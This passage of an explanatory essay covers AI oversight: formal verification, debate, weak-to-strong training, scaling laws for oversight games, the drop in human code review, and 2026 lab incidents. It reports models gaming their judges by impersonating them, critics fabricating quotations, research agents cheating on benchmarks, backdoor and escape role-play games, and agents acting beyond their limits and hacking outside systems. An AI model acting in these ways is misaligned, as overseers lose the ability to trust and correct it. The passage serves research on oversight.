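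*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) sets out more fully what such a guarantee would need. Its authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Stuart Russell, another signatory of the 2014 article. The guarantee would need three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a fatal accident is below one in a million.

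Such a guarantee is only as good as the world model. Let ε be the highest chance of harm that the proof allows if the model is right, and let δ be the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. In the worst case, harm is certain whenever the model is wrong, so all we can conclude is:

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

If the proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model it relies on is seriously wrong, the overall limit is just over 1%. A better proof would barely lower that limit. This problem almost disappears in pure mathematics, because an object such as the zeta function is fully specified by its definition, so the definition can't describe it inaccurately.

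Formal proof already works well for some software inside machines. In 2009, Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, met its specification. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof and its tools took roughly 20 person-years. A project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA later put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave hackers access to one part of the software, but they could not break into the rest.

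Even that proof assumes that the hardware behaves as expected. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could change data in a row of a memory chip that it had no permission to touch, by repeatedly reading a neighbouring row. They called this effect Rowhammer. An attacker could use it to defeat software even if a valid proof covered that software, because the proof assumed that memory keeps its contents. A superintelligence looking for a way around a guarantee would presumably search for false assumptions like this one.

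Andrew Dickson criticised both proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that people can prove things about symbols and models, but not directly about the world, and that the threats people care about most, such as a new pathogen, are far too complex to model in enough detail. A guarantee about a physical device would also require people to keep inspecting the device, because somebody could alter it after the proof was finished. He doubted that AI would help much with these problems in time.

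Supporters can partly answer this objection by using pessimistic assumptions in the model. Engineers who do not know a beam's exact strength can assume the weakest plausible value, and a proof based on that assumption still holds if the beam is stronger. The method works when people know what they are uncertain about, but it is much less useful for a new molecule in the human body, where treating every unknown effect as harmful would rule out every new drug.

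Since 2025, AI has removed much of the difficulty of writing proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, tested language models on thousands of specifications, asking for programs and proofs that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny but only 27% in Lean. About a year later, Claude was writing Lean proofs millions of lines long. Checkers such as con-leche have also made the last part of the process more trustworthy. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for a programme based on the 2024 framework, with Dalrymple as its first director. The advances in writing and checking proofs answer Dickson's doubts about proofs much better than his doubts about modelling the world.

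People would still have to decide what the proofs should establish. In the late 1950s, doctors thought thalidomide was an unusually safe sedative because even large doses rarely killed anyone, but it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Thalidomide would have met a formal specification that required only that the drug help adults sleep without poisoning them.

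It is hard to specify that a result must be "harmless", because the word has no agreed formal definition. By one natural definition, an action harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley imagined Batman buying golf clubs as a present for Robin, then deciding to keep them. By this definition Batman has harmed Robin, who would have been better off with the clubs, but hardly anyone would say so. Later definitions compare the result with some default instead, so somebody has to choose the default. People may disagree about which default to use for a new drug that helps most patients and kills a few, and an AI system cannot settle that disagreement with a proof.

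A weapon is supposed to harm someone, so its specification has to define whom it may harm, when and on whose orders. Some of these requirements can be formally proved. A government could demand proof that a missile's software never launches it without a valid code. It could not get such proof that the missile's explosive will stay stable after ten years in a hot warehouse, so it would have to test samples. Even a perfect guarantee that the missile hits whatever its operators aim at would not stop them from misusing it.

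### When checking is as hard as finding

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks people are wrong to conclude from examples like factoring that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he points out that such examples come from a class of problems that computer scientists define partly by how easy the answers are to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops, but no method can always establish whether an arbitrary program halts.

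The person writing a program can choose a design that is easy to reason about, but the person checking it has to work with the design they are given. A misaligned AI system could exploit this by choosing a design that is especially hard to inspect.

Claims that something exists also tend to be easier to check than claims that nothing of some kind exists. Expert reviewers looking for attacks on the signature scheme HAWK missed one that Claude later found, but HAWK's designers could confirm that it worked. The claim that a weapon works is usually of the first kind, and an army can check it by watching a missile hit its target. The claim that a system is safe is usually of the second kind, and nobody can observe the system in every possible situation to confirm that it never does anything dangerous.

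Wentworth has argued that people overlook faults even in ordinary products, such as the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, which pulls warm air in from outside to replace it. Buyers feel the cool air in front of the machine and give it good reviews. Paul Christiano disputed how serious this fault is, and has argued that in most fields people can evaluate research far more easily than they can produce it. Engineers and scientists rely on this every day, but they usually evaluate work by people of roughly their own ability, who are rarely trying to get a bad design past them.

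A supervisor's one good answer to Wentworth's counterexample is to refuse any program that comes without a proof that it halts. The AI system then has to find the proof, and the supervisor only has to check it. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal applies the same rule to machines. Where nobody can write a specification to prove a design against, people have to fall back on weaker checks, such as asking other AI systems to criticise the design or debate its merits.

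Refusing everything unproved also means refusing some things that work. Some programs halt even though nobody can find a proof that they do, and a design may be safe without anyone being able to write down what "safe" means for it. A government that followed the rule strictly would have to turn down working weapons while a rival with lower standards built them.

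## How oversight weakens as the capability gap widens

Nobody can specify exactly what makes a research plan promising or a military strategy wise, so nobody can check one the way Lean checks a proof. Scalable oversight methods let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger systems without such a check. Two of the best known are debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge, and weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from examples that a weaker one has labelled.

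### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, a method in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a human or a weaker AI model decides which is right. The judge does not need to be able to solve the problem. If one debater presents a thousand-line calculation with a mistake in line 612, the other can point to the mistake, and the judge only has to check that line. The method assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

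In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", the judge was a simple program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

Researchers then moved on to questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In a 2024 experiment led by Akbir Khan, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. But the debaters could quote the story, so they may have helped mainly by supplying missing information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Someone supervising a superintelligence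 might have every relevant document and still be unable to tell whether its plan was sound.

Outside such experiments, people usually question a single model and decide whether to accept its answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to "consultancy", which researchers use as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer that may be wrong, and a judge can question it. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than they were after a debate. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

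*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people without hiding any text from them. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know about, and about half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Participants had to pick the true statement from a pair. They were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and 57.6% of the time afterwards. The debates clearly helped, but accuracy was still only 7.6 percentage points above chance. Consultancy made no significant difference.

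When several people voted after reading a debate, with more weight for those who were more confident, their accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 45.8% for individual judges. Discussing the question with each other did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges gained less. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time but a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. This casts some doubt on the assumption that lies are easy to refute. The pattern reversed on panels of different models, where judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%.

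Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps some AI judges and not others. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model of the same strength agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong answers. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges who had a critic did much less checking of their own and instead summarised its objection.

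Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the second condition is worrying for anyone supervising a much stronger system. A judge can verify that a program gives the wrong output for a given input. But if the flaw in a weapon design depends on physics the judge does not know, the judge cannot verify even a correct objection and can only decide whether to trust whoever raised it.

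Debaters could also cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The paper reports that this method beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, who found a consensus easier to verify than competing sophisticated arguments. Stronger judges did slightly better with debate. Cooperation also removes some of debate's protection, because two misaligned advisers could agree on the same falsehood.

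### Training a model against a weaker judge

Developers want to use debate to train models as well as to check finished answers. An AI judge can score a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to do more of whatever scores well. The model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task, a problem known as reward hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with and without a critic, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They used the correct answers only to track the model's accuracy. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's answers contained comments impersonating the judge or the critic.

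The critic earned a reward whenever the judge rejected an answer. With the critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Without it, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Training on the known answers instead of a judge's opinions reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small. Avoiding the decline matters more, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training.

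In the experiment, Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The model then learned to fool the judge faster. Adding a round in which the model replied to the critic made up for much of the loss.

The critic learned to cheat too. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations and claimed that the other model had misread the question. In early trials with no word limit, it won almost every debate by being long-winded. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also warn that questions without clear right answers may be harder, because the judge has less to check a persuasive argument against.

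### How to score an oversight method

Most experiments on debate measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that a judge who simply believed everything would score very well today, because current models usually tell the truth. That judge would provide no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much better an AI system does by telling the truth than by lying:

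score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the system argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the system argues for that instead. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. If the difference is zero, honesty gives the system no advantage over lying.

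Debate did best in a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge decide alone, apparently because questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The models that lied had been told to, so the test does not show how well debate would work against a system that had its own reasons for deceiving people and had practised doing so.

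### Weak-to-strong training

A weak supervisor might not have to judge every answer if a stronger model could work out what the supervisor was trying to teach. In 2023, OpenAI researchers led by Collin Burns trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a far weaker GPT-2-level model. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the stronger model recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two. This was surprising because it was trained to reproduce the weaker model's labels, including the mistakes. One explanation is that the stronger model already had most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels only had to show it which task to do.

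The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives it as:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the same strong model gets when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

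A strong model trained on too many of a weaker model's labels can lose its advantage over that model, according to large experiments cited in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that directly imitating weaker models can also damage abilities the strong model already has. It proposes comparing two weak models, one better than the other at some task, and teaching the strong model only the difference between them.

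Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for better methods themselves. Two Anthropic researchers had spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then raised this to 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. But it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

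Some of the agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. It also warned that AI systems' research ideas could become "alien science", much harder for people to verify.

Researchers can calculate the recovered gap only because they have the correct answers. If a system were better than every human at judging weapon designs, nobody could supply the correct labels needed to measure the ceiling. A strong model might also learn to predict what its teacher believes, including the teacher's mistakes, and this would look the same as learning the truth on every question the teacher could label.

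### Rating the overseer and the system

Comparing one weak judge with one strong model says little about how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this with a large range of models. The team, which included Max Tegmark, treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system trying to get past it, and gave each player an Elo rating, as in chess. The chance that the overseer wins is:

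p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

E_G is the overseer's rating in the game and E_H is the rating of the system it oversees. Only the difference matters.

| How far the overseer's rating is behind | Chance that the overseer wins |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 100 points | 36% |
| 200 points | 24% |
| 400 points | 9.1% |
| 800 points | 1.0% |

Each model also has a rating for its general ability. Engels and colleagues suggest that skill at a particular game is flat at first, then rises with general ability, then becomes flat again. For example, a slightly cleverer toddler would still lose every game of chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are at other things. The same pattern appeared when models wrote programs to play a simple counting game, and scores levelled off once they had found the winning strategy.

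Oversight depends heavily on where the second flat part begins, because skill stops rising there. If people can reach it, a superintelligence gains nothing from being cleverer than they are. Checking a formal proof comes close to this case. If the system's skill keeps rising long after the overseer's has levelled off, oversight gets steadily worse.

Engels and colleagues then had models play four games. In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, the judge is the overseer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor.

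More capable models were better overseers in all four games, though the improvement in Backdoor Code was slight. More capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, and more capable models were no better at escaping in Wargames. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker much more than the overseer. The better attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they did not hide it more cleverly.

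### When each system oversees the next

People might oversee a much stronger system through a chain of intermediate ones. They would first examine a system slightly more capable than themselves. Once they had approved it, that system would examine a more capable one, and so on. This approach, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight, works only if every step works.

Take the simplest case, in which each extra point of general ability adds one point to a system's rating in the game, whether it is overseeing or being overseen. Let G be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, D how many points the first overseer is behind the final system in the game, and n the number of equal steps. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is:

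P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))]^n

The table gives the results for a general gap of 400 points.

| First overseer against the final system | Steps | Overseer's position at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points behind | 1 | 400 behind | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 400 points behind | 2 | 200 behind | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| Level | 1 | Level | 50.0% | 50.0% |
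| Level | 2 | 200 ahead | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| Level | 3 | 267 ahead | 82.3% | 55.7% |

Suppose an overseer is 400 points behind in general ability and the oversight game favours neither side, so it is also 400 points behind in the game. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points makes each step easier, but the overseer is still likely to lose each one and has to win both. More steps make this worse. With ten steps of 40 points, the overseer's chance of winning each step is slightly less than even, and its chance of winning all ten is about 0.03%.

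If an overseer is 400 points less able than its opponent but has an even chance of winning, the game must give overseers a 400-point head start. With two steps, the overseer at each step faces an easier opponent and keeps the full head start, so it is likely to win each game. A third step raises the chance of winning each game only slightly and adds another game that could be lost, so the chance of winning them all falls. By the formula, two steps are better than one at this gap only if the head start is more than about 174 points.

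A chain therefore increases an advantage overseers already have, but it cannot turn a game they tend to lose into one they tend to win. Suppose the first overseer starts with a large lead of 400 points over the final system. A two-step chain would succeed about 94% of the time. If developers had to repeat this for every new generation of AI, and one failure meant losing control permanently, their chance of still having control after 11 generations would be about 50%. By comparison, American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 per year.

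### What the four games predict

Engels and colleagues used the results of their games to estimate how often oversight would succeed at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each game. Their estimates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The figure for Debate is barely above chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time. In the other games, a random overseer would almost never win.

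These figures are extrapolations. The models in the study spanned only 274 rating points, so the estimates for a gap of 400 assume that the trends continue in straight lines beyond the range tested. The general ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. Those votes also reward a pleasant style, which may have little to do with the ability to deceive an overseer or catch a deception.

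Engels and colleagues also had the models role-play, telling them to hide a backdoor or plan an escape, and another model decided whether the escape had worked. A system that could write a clever plan for manipulating a scientist might fail to carry it out, while one with its own goal of escaping might try harder than one following a prompt. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, far weaker than the models of December 2026. The models overseeing it were also far weaker than those of December 2026, so we can't infer from the progress since then which side now has the advantage.

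The model of nested oversight also assumes that each game is separate and that winning it makes a system fit to oversee the next. In practice, an overseer may approve a system merely because it found nothing wrong. Two debaters could also collude against the judge, though the experiment assumed they would not.

For these reasons, 9.4% and 51.7% are poor forecasts of the chance of controlling a superintelligence. The more useful result is that the type of task can matter as much as the size of the capability gap. Developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer has a large head start and extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the system.

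### Chess with missing pieces

A strong chess player can give a weaker one a head start by removing some of their own pieces, which is called giving odds. Some versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, specialise in playing at odds. The best chess programs are rated at around 3,600 and the best humans at about 2,850. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but if they were, a 750-point gap would mean that the human would score about 1% against the program.

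In November 2025, strong players in Jerusalem played 31 slow games against the chess program Leela, which started each one without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. It performed like a player rated 2,321, so the missing rook may have lowered its rating by more than 1,000 points. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the matches, estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would have an even chance against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight. An advantage in material can therefore offset a very large difference in skill, but only for players who make very few mistakes. In each of the five games Leela lost, its opponent's accuracy was at least 97%, as measured by another chess program.

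Having time to think also helped the human players a lot. In fast games with an extra rook, members of the world's top 50 scored nine wins, 11 draws and 39 losses against Leela. Kaufman estimates that Leela's level was about 600 points higher in those games than in the slow ones. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, lost a match 14–2 with an extra knight and then another 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more difference.

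In March 2026, the chess engine Leela played long series of fast games against several grandmasters, starting without its queen while its opponents gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest fast players, beat it, by 20 points to 14.

With a large enough advantage, even a beginner can beat a strong chess program. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of games played online, had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess in their life. They beat the program Leela after about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter exchanged pieces whenever possible, until Leela had so few possible moves that a beginner could check each one for danger. According to the analysis, online results may also make Leela look better than it is, because people who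 start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a harder game.

In these games, even expert players badly underestimated how large a head start they needed, which suggests that practical advantages don't easily outweigh intelligence. But the games also count against the view that a much more intelligent opponent always wins.

An overseer's equivalent of extra pieces is any advantage that a system cannot gain by cleverness alone. The overseer may control the computers the system runs on, decide which tools it can use, and keep it from learning how people are watching it. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes advocates of such measures, who add that a system caught in one failed attempt may have little chance to practise another, while people testing the defences can try repeatedly. The overseer can also take more time, like the players in Jerusalem, or restrict the system to a few actions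 that people can check, as the beginner did.

Overseers can also give these advantages away, whereas the rules of chess stop a player from restoring an opponent's missing rook mid-game. According to the analysis, overseers might keep a system near the human level, but if a confined system fails to solve the problem its developers care about, they will make it smarter and give it more tools.

A chess player can also see every piece on the board, whereas an overseer may not know how capable a system is, or whether it has already obtained a password or persuaded an employee to help. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day against Leela, then improved with practice. Overseers can practise on weaker systems and in simulations, but if a system escapes, they may not get another chance to contain it.

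## Whether human oversight is failing in practice

Debate and the other oversight methods described so far are still experimental. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using one in production. Laboratories mostly rely on people to read what AI systems write, and increasingly on other AI systems to do that reading.

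Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI will produce more than humans have time to review long before its output becomes too difficult for them to understand, as with the imagined review team that could understand any weapon design but had time for only two a month. In the Elo model, even a weak overseer plays every game, but a busy overseer may leave some AI output unreviewed. If they are right, human oversight could fail even without a superintelligence.

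### More code than people can read

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company counts the lines it can trace to Claude, and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest, so people wrote less than 20% by hand. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar figures of 80% from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and 75% from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who added that engineers approve the code. None of these figures measures how much of the code anyone read.

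The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more code doesn't necessarily mean better software. But it is a fair measure of how much more code reviewers have to check. If reviewing a colleague's code used to take an hour a day, it would now take eight hours at the same pace.

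In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to eliminate one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Claude made about 36 fixes per working day, so an engineer who did nothing but review them would have had about 13 minutes for each.

AI's share of research is harder to measure than its share of code. According to Anthropic figures that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that, under this definition, a person can approve work without understanding it.

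Some researchers admit that they have stopped looking closely. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A colleague who posts as roon said that staff had to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another had produced, and that people had still been reading the code one or two model generations earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, and colleagues who still read everything carefully have less reason to post about it.

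Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its codebase. In a test on old changes, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is an improvement, since expert engineers had missed those bugs, but Claude would still have missed the other two-thirds. Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended programming tasks rose to 76% in May. Another copy of Claude judges which attempts succeed, so the company's assessment of Claude depends partly on Claude's own judgment.

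Outsiders cannot count how carefully people at the laboratories review code, but they can count comments in public projects. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 open-source code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. Their monthly figures for changes that a person reviewed, leaving out accounts that submit changes in bulk, imply these totals:

| | March 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
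| Reviewed changes | 13,557 | 33,275 |
| Lines of code in those changes | 5.0 million | 21.2 million |
| Reviewers' comments on particular lines | about 19,600 | about 36,600 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Reviewers wrote nearly twice as many comments, but they had more than four times as many lines to read. Part of the growth comes from projects that were new or quiet in 2024. But even in projects that were active throughout, comments per line fell by about half for changes with no sign of AI use and by almost two-thirds for changes with some sign of it.

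Reviewers may understand the code as well as before and still leave fewer comments, because better code needs fewer corrections and automatic reviewers may catch trivial faults first. People still formally reviewed nearly 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, about the same share as in 2024. Among changes from accounts that submit in bulk, the share reviewed fell from about half to 20%, but it was still 44% in the projects active throughout, so much of the fall came from a change in the mix of projects. The data suggest that reviewers are stretched but not that they have given up, though conditions inside the laboratories could be better or worse.

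### Losing the skill to supervise

Finding a fault in someone else's program takes skill, and people may lose that skill if they no longer write programs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial control rooms. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Handling a failure is usually harder than routine work, so the operator needs more skill than before but gets less practice. People also cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens.

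Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that later operators would not have this experience. Senior engineers at AI laboratories are in the same position as those first operators, because they learned to program before AI could do it for them. The worst effects on oversight may therefore not appear until their successors take over.

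Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested part of this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill a reviewer needs most. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

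Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than those who simply handed it the work, though they may have been keener to learn in the first place. The experiment lasted only about an hour and involved a new skill. It supports Bainbridge's worry about later generations, but it cannot show whether experts forget what they already know.

### Low risk because of limited abilities

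In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the period up to 15 July, called the risk "low". In February the company had called it "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that judgement in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.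 Based partly on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

It matters a great deal why the risk is low. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable of causing one, and to get past the safeguards:

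chance of catastrophe = m × c × s

Here m is the chance that the model is misaligned, c is the chance that a misaligned model would be capable enough, and s is the chance that the safeguards would then fail. With invented values of 10%, 1% and 50%, their product is 0.05%, which looks reassuring. If the next model is far more capable and c rises to 50%, the product rises 50-fold to 2.5%, even though the training and safeguards are no worse. The safeguards would then have to fail only 1% of the time to bring it back to 0.05%.

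In practice, s would probably rise with c, because a more capable model is better at getting past safeguards. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that a model would have a hidden misalignment that affected its behaviour everywhere, but claimed only that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if one did. One limit it listed for its analysis was that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

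Nobody knows exactly how much protection the models' limitations still offer. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 very hard software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what it could do. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research, so METR thought it probably could not fully automate projects lasting several weeks. By late September, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it was unlikely to fully automate AI research.

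Anthropic has also set an early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If so, the warning should have been triggered before anyone was sure the models had crossed it.

METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Globaia's summary, progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. The AI mainly helped human researchers and could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. Faster progress leaves less time to improve the safeguards before the models'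 limitations disappear.

The rest of the world has to take much of this on trust. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has. That is far more access than outside inspectors usually get. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

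Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She also thinks it is hard to tell whether models that score well on alignment tests have merely learned to do well on them. She wants inspectors to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can disagree with their judgement. Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some of it secret, but secrecy leaves only a handful of people able to judge whether oversight is working.

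### Attention and containment

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the limits people had set, and some broke into other organisations' computers. People lost control mostly for reasons other than the agents' work being too clever to understand, so these incidents only superficially resemble the failure of control feared in the 2014 article.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that four of the company's cases happened during tests of hacking ability that a single outside partner had built. A configuration mistake gave Claude access to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation without it. This was a failure of containment that a simple network check could have prevented.

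Human attention also fell short when Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of Claude's work. The search left out some records that belonged in it, and the company learned only in August about an incident from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A person who spent one minute on each of those would need about 77 working years. The wider search found no other case as serious, but most of that conclusion depends on trusting Claude to assess its own behaviour.

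Another lapse took even less expertise to understand. Anthropic has filters that stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web reports that for eleven months these filters did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors, and the company did not notice.

California sued OpenAI in November over the agents' attacks. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The court has not yet ruled on the claim. This allegation is also about containment and attention, and it does not depend on anyone having failed to understand the agents' methods.

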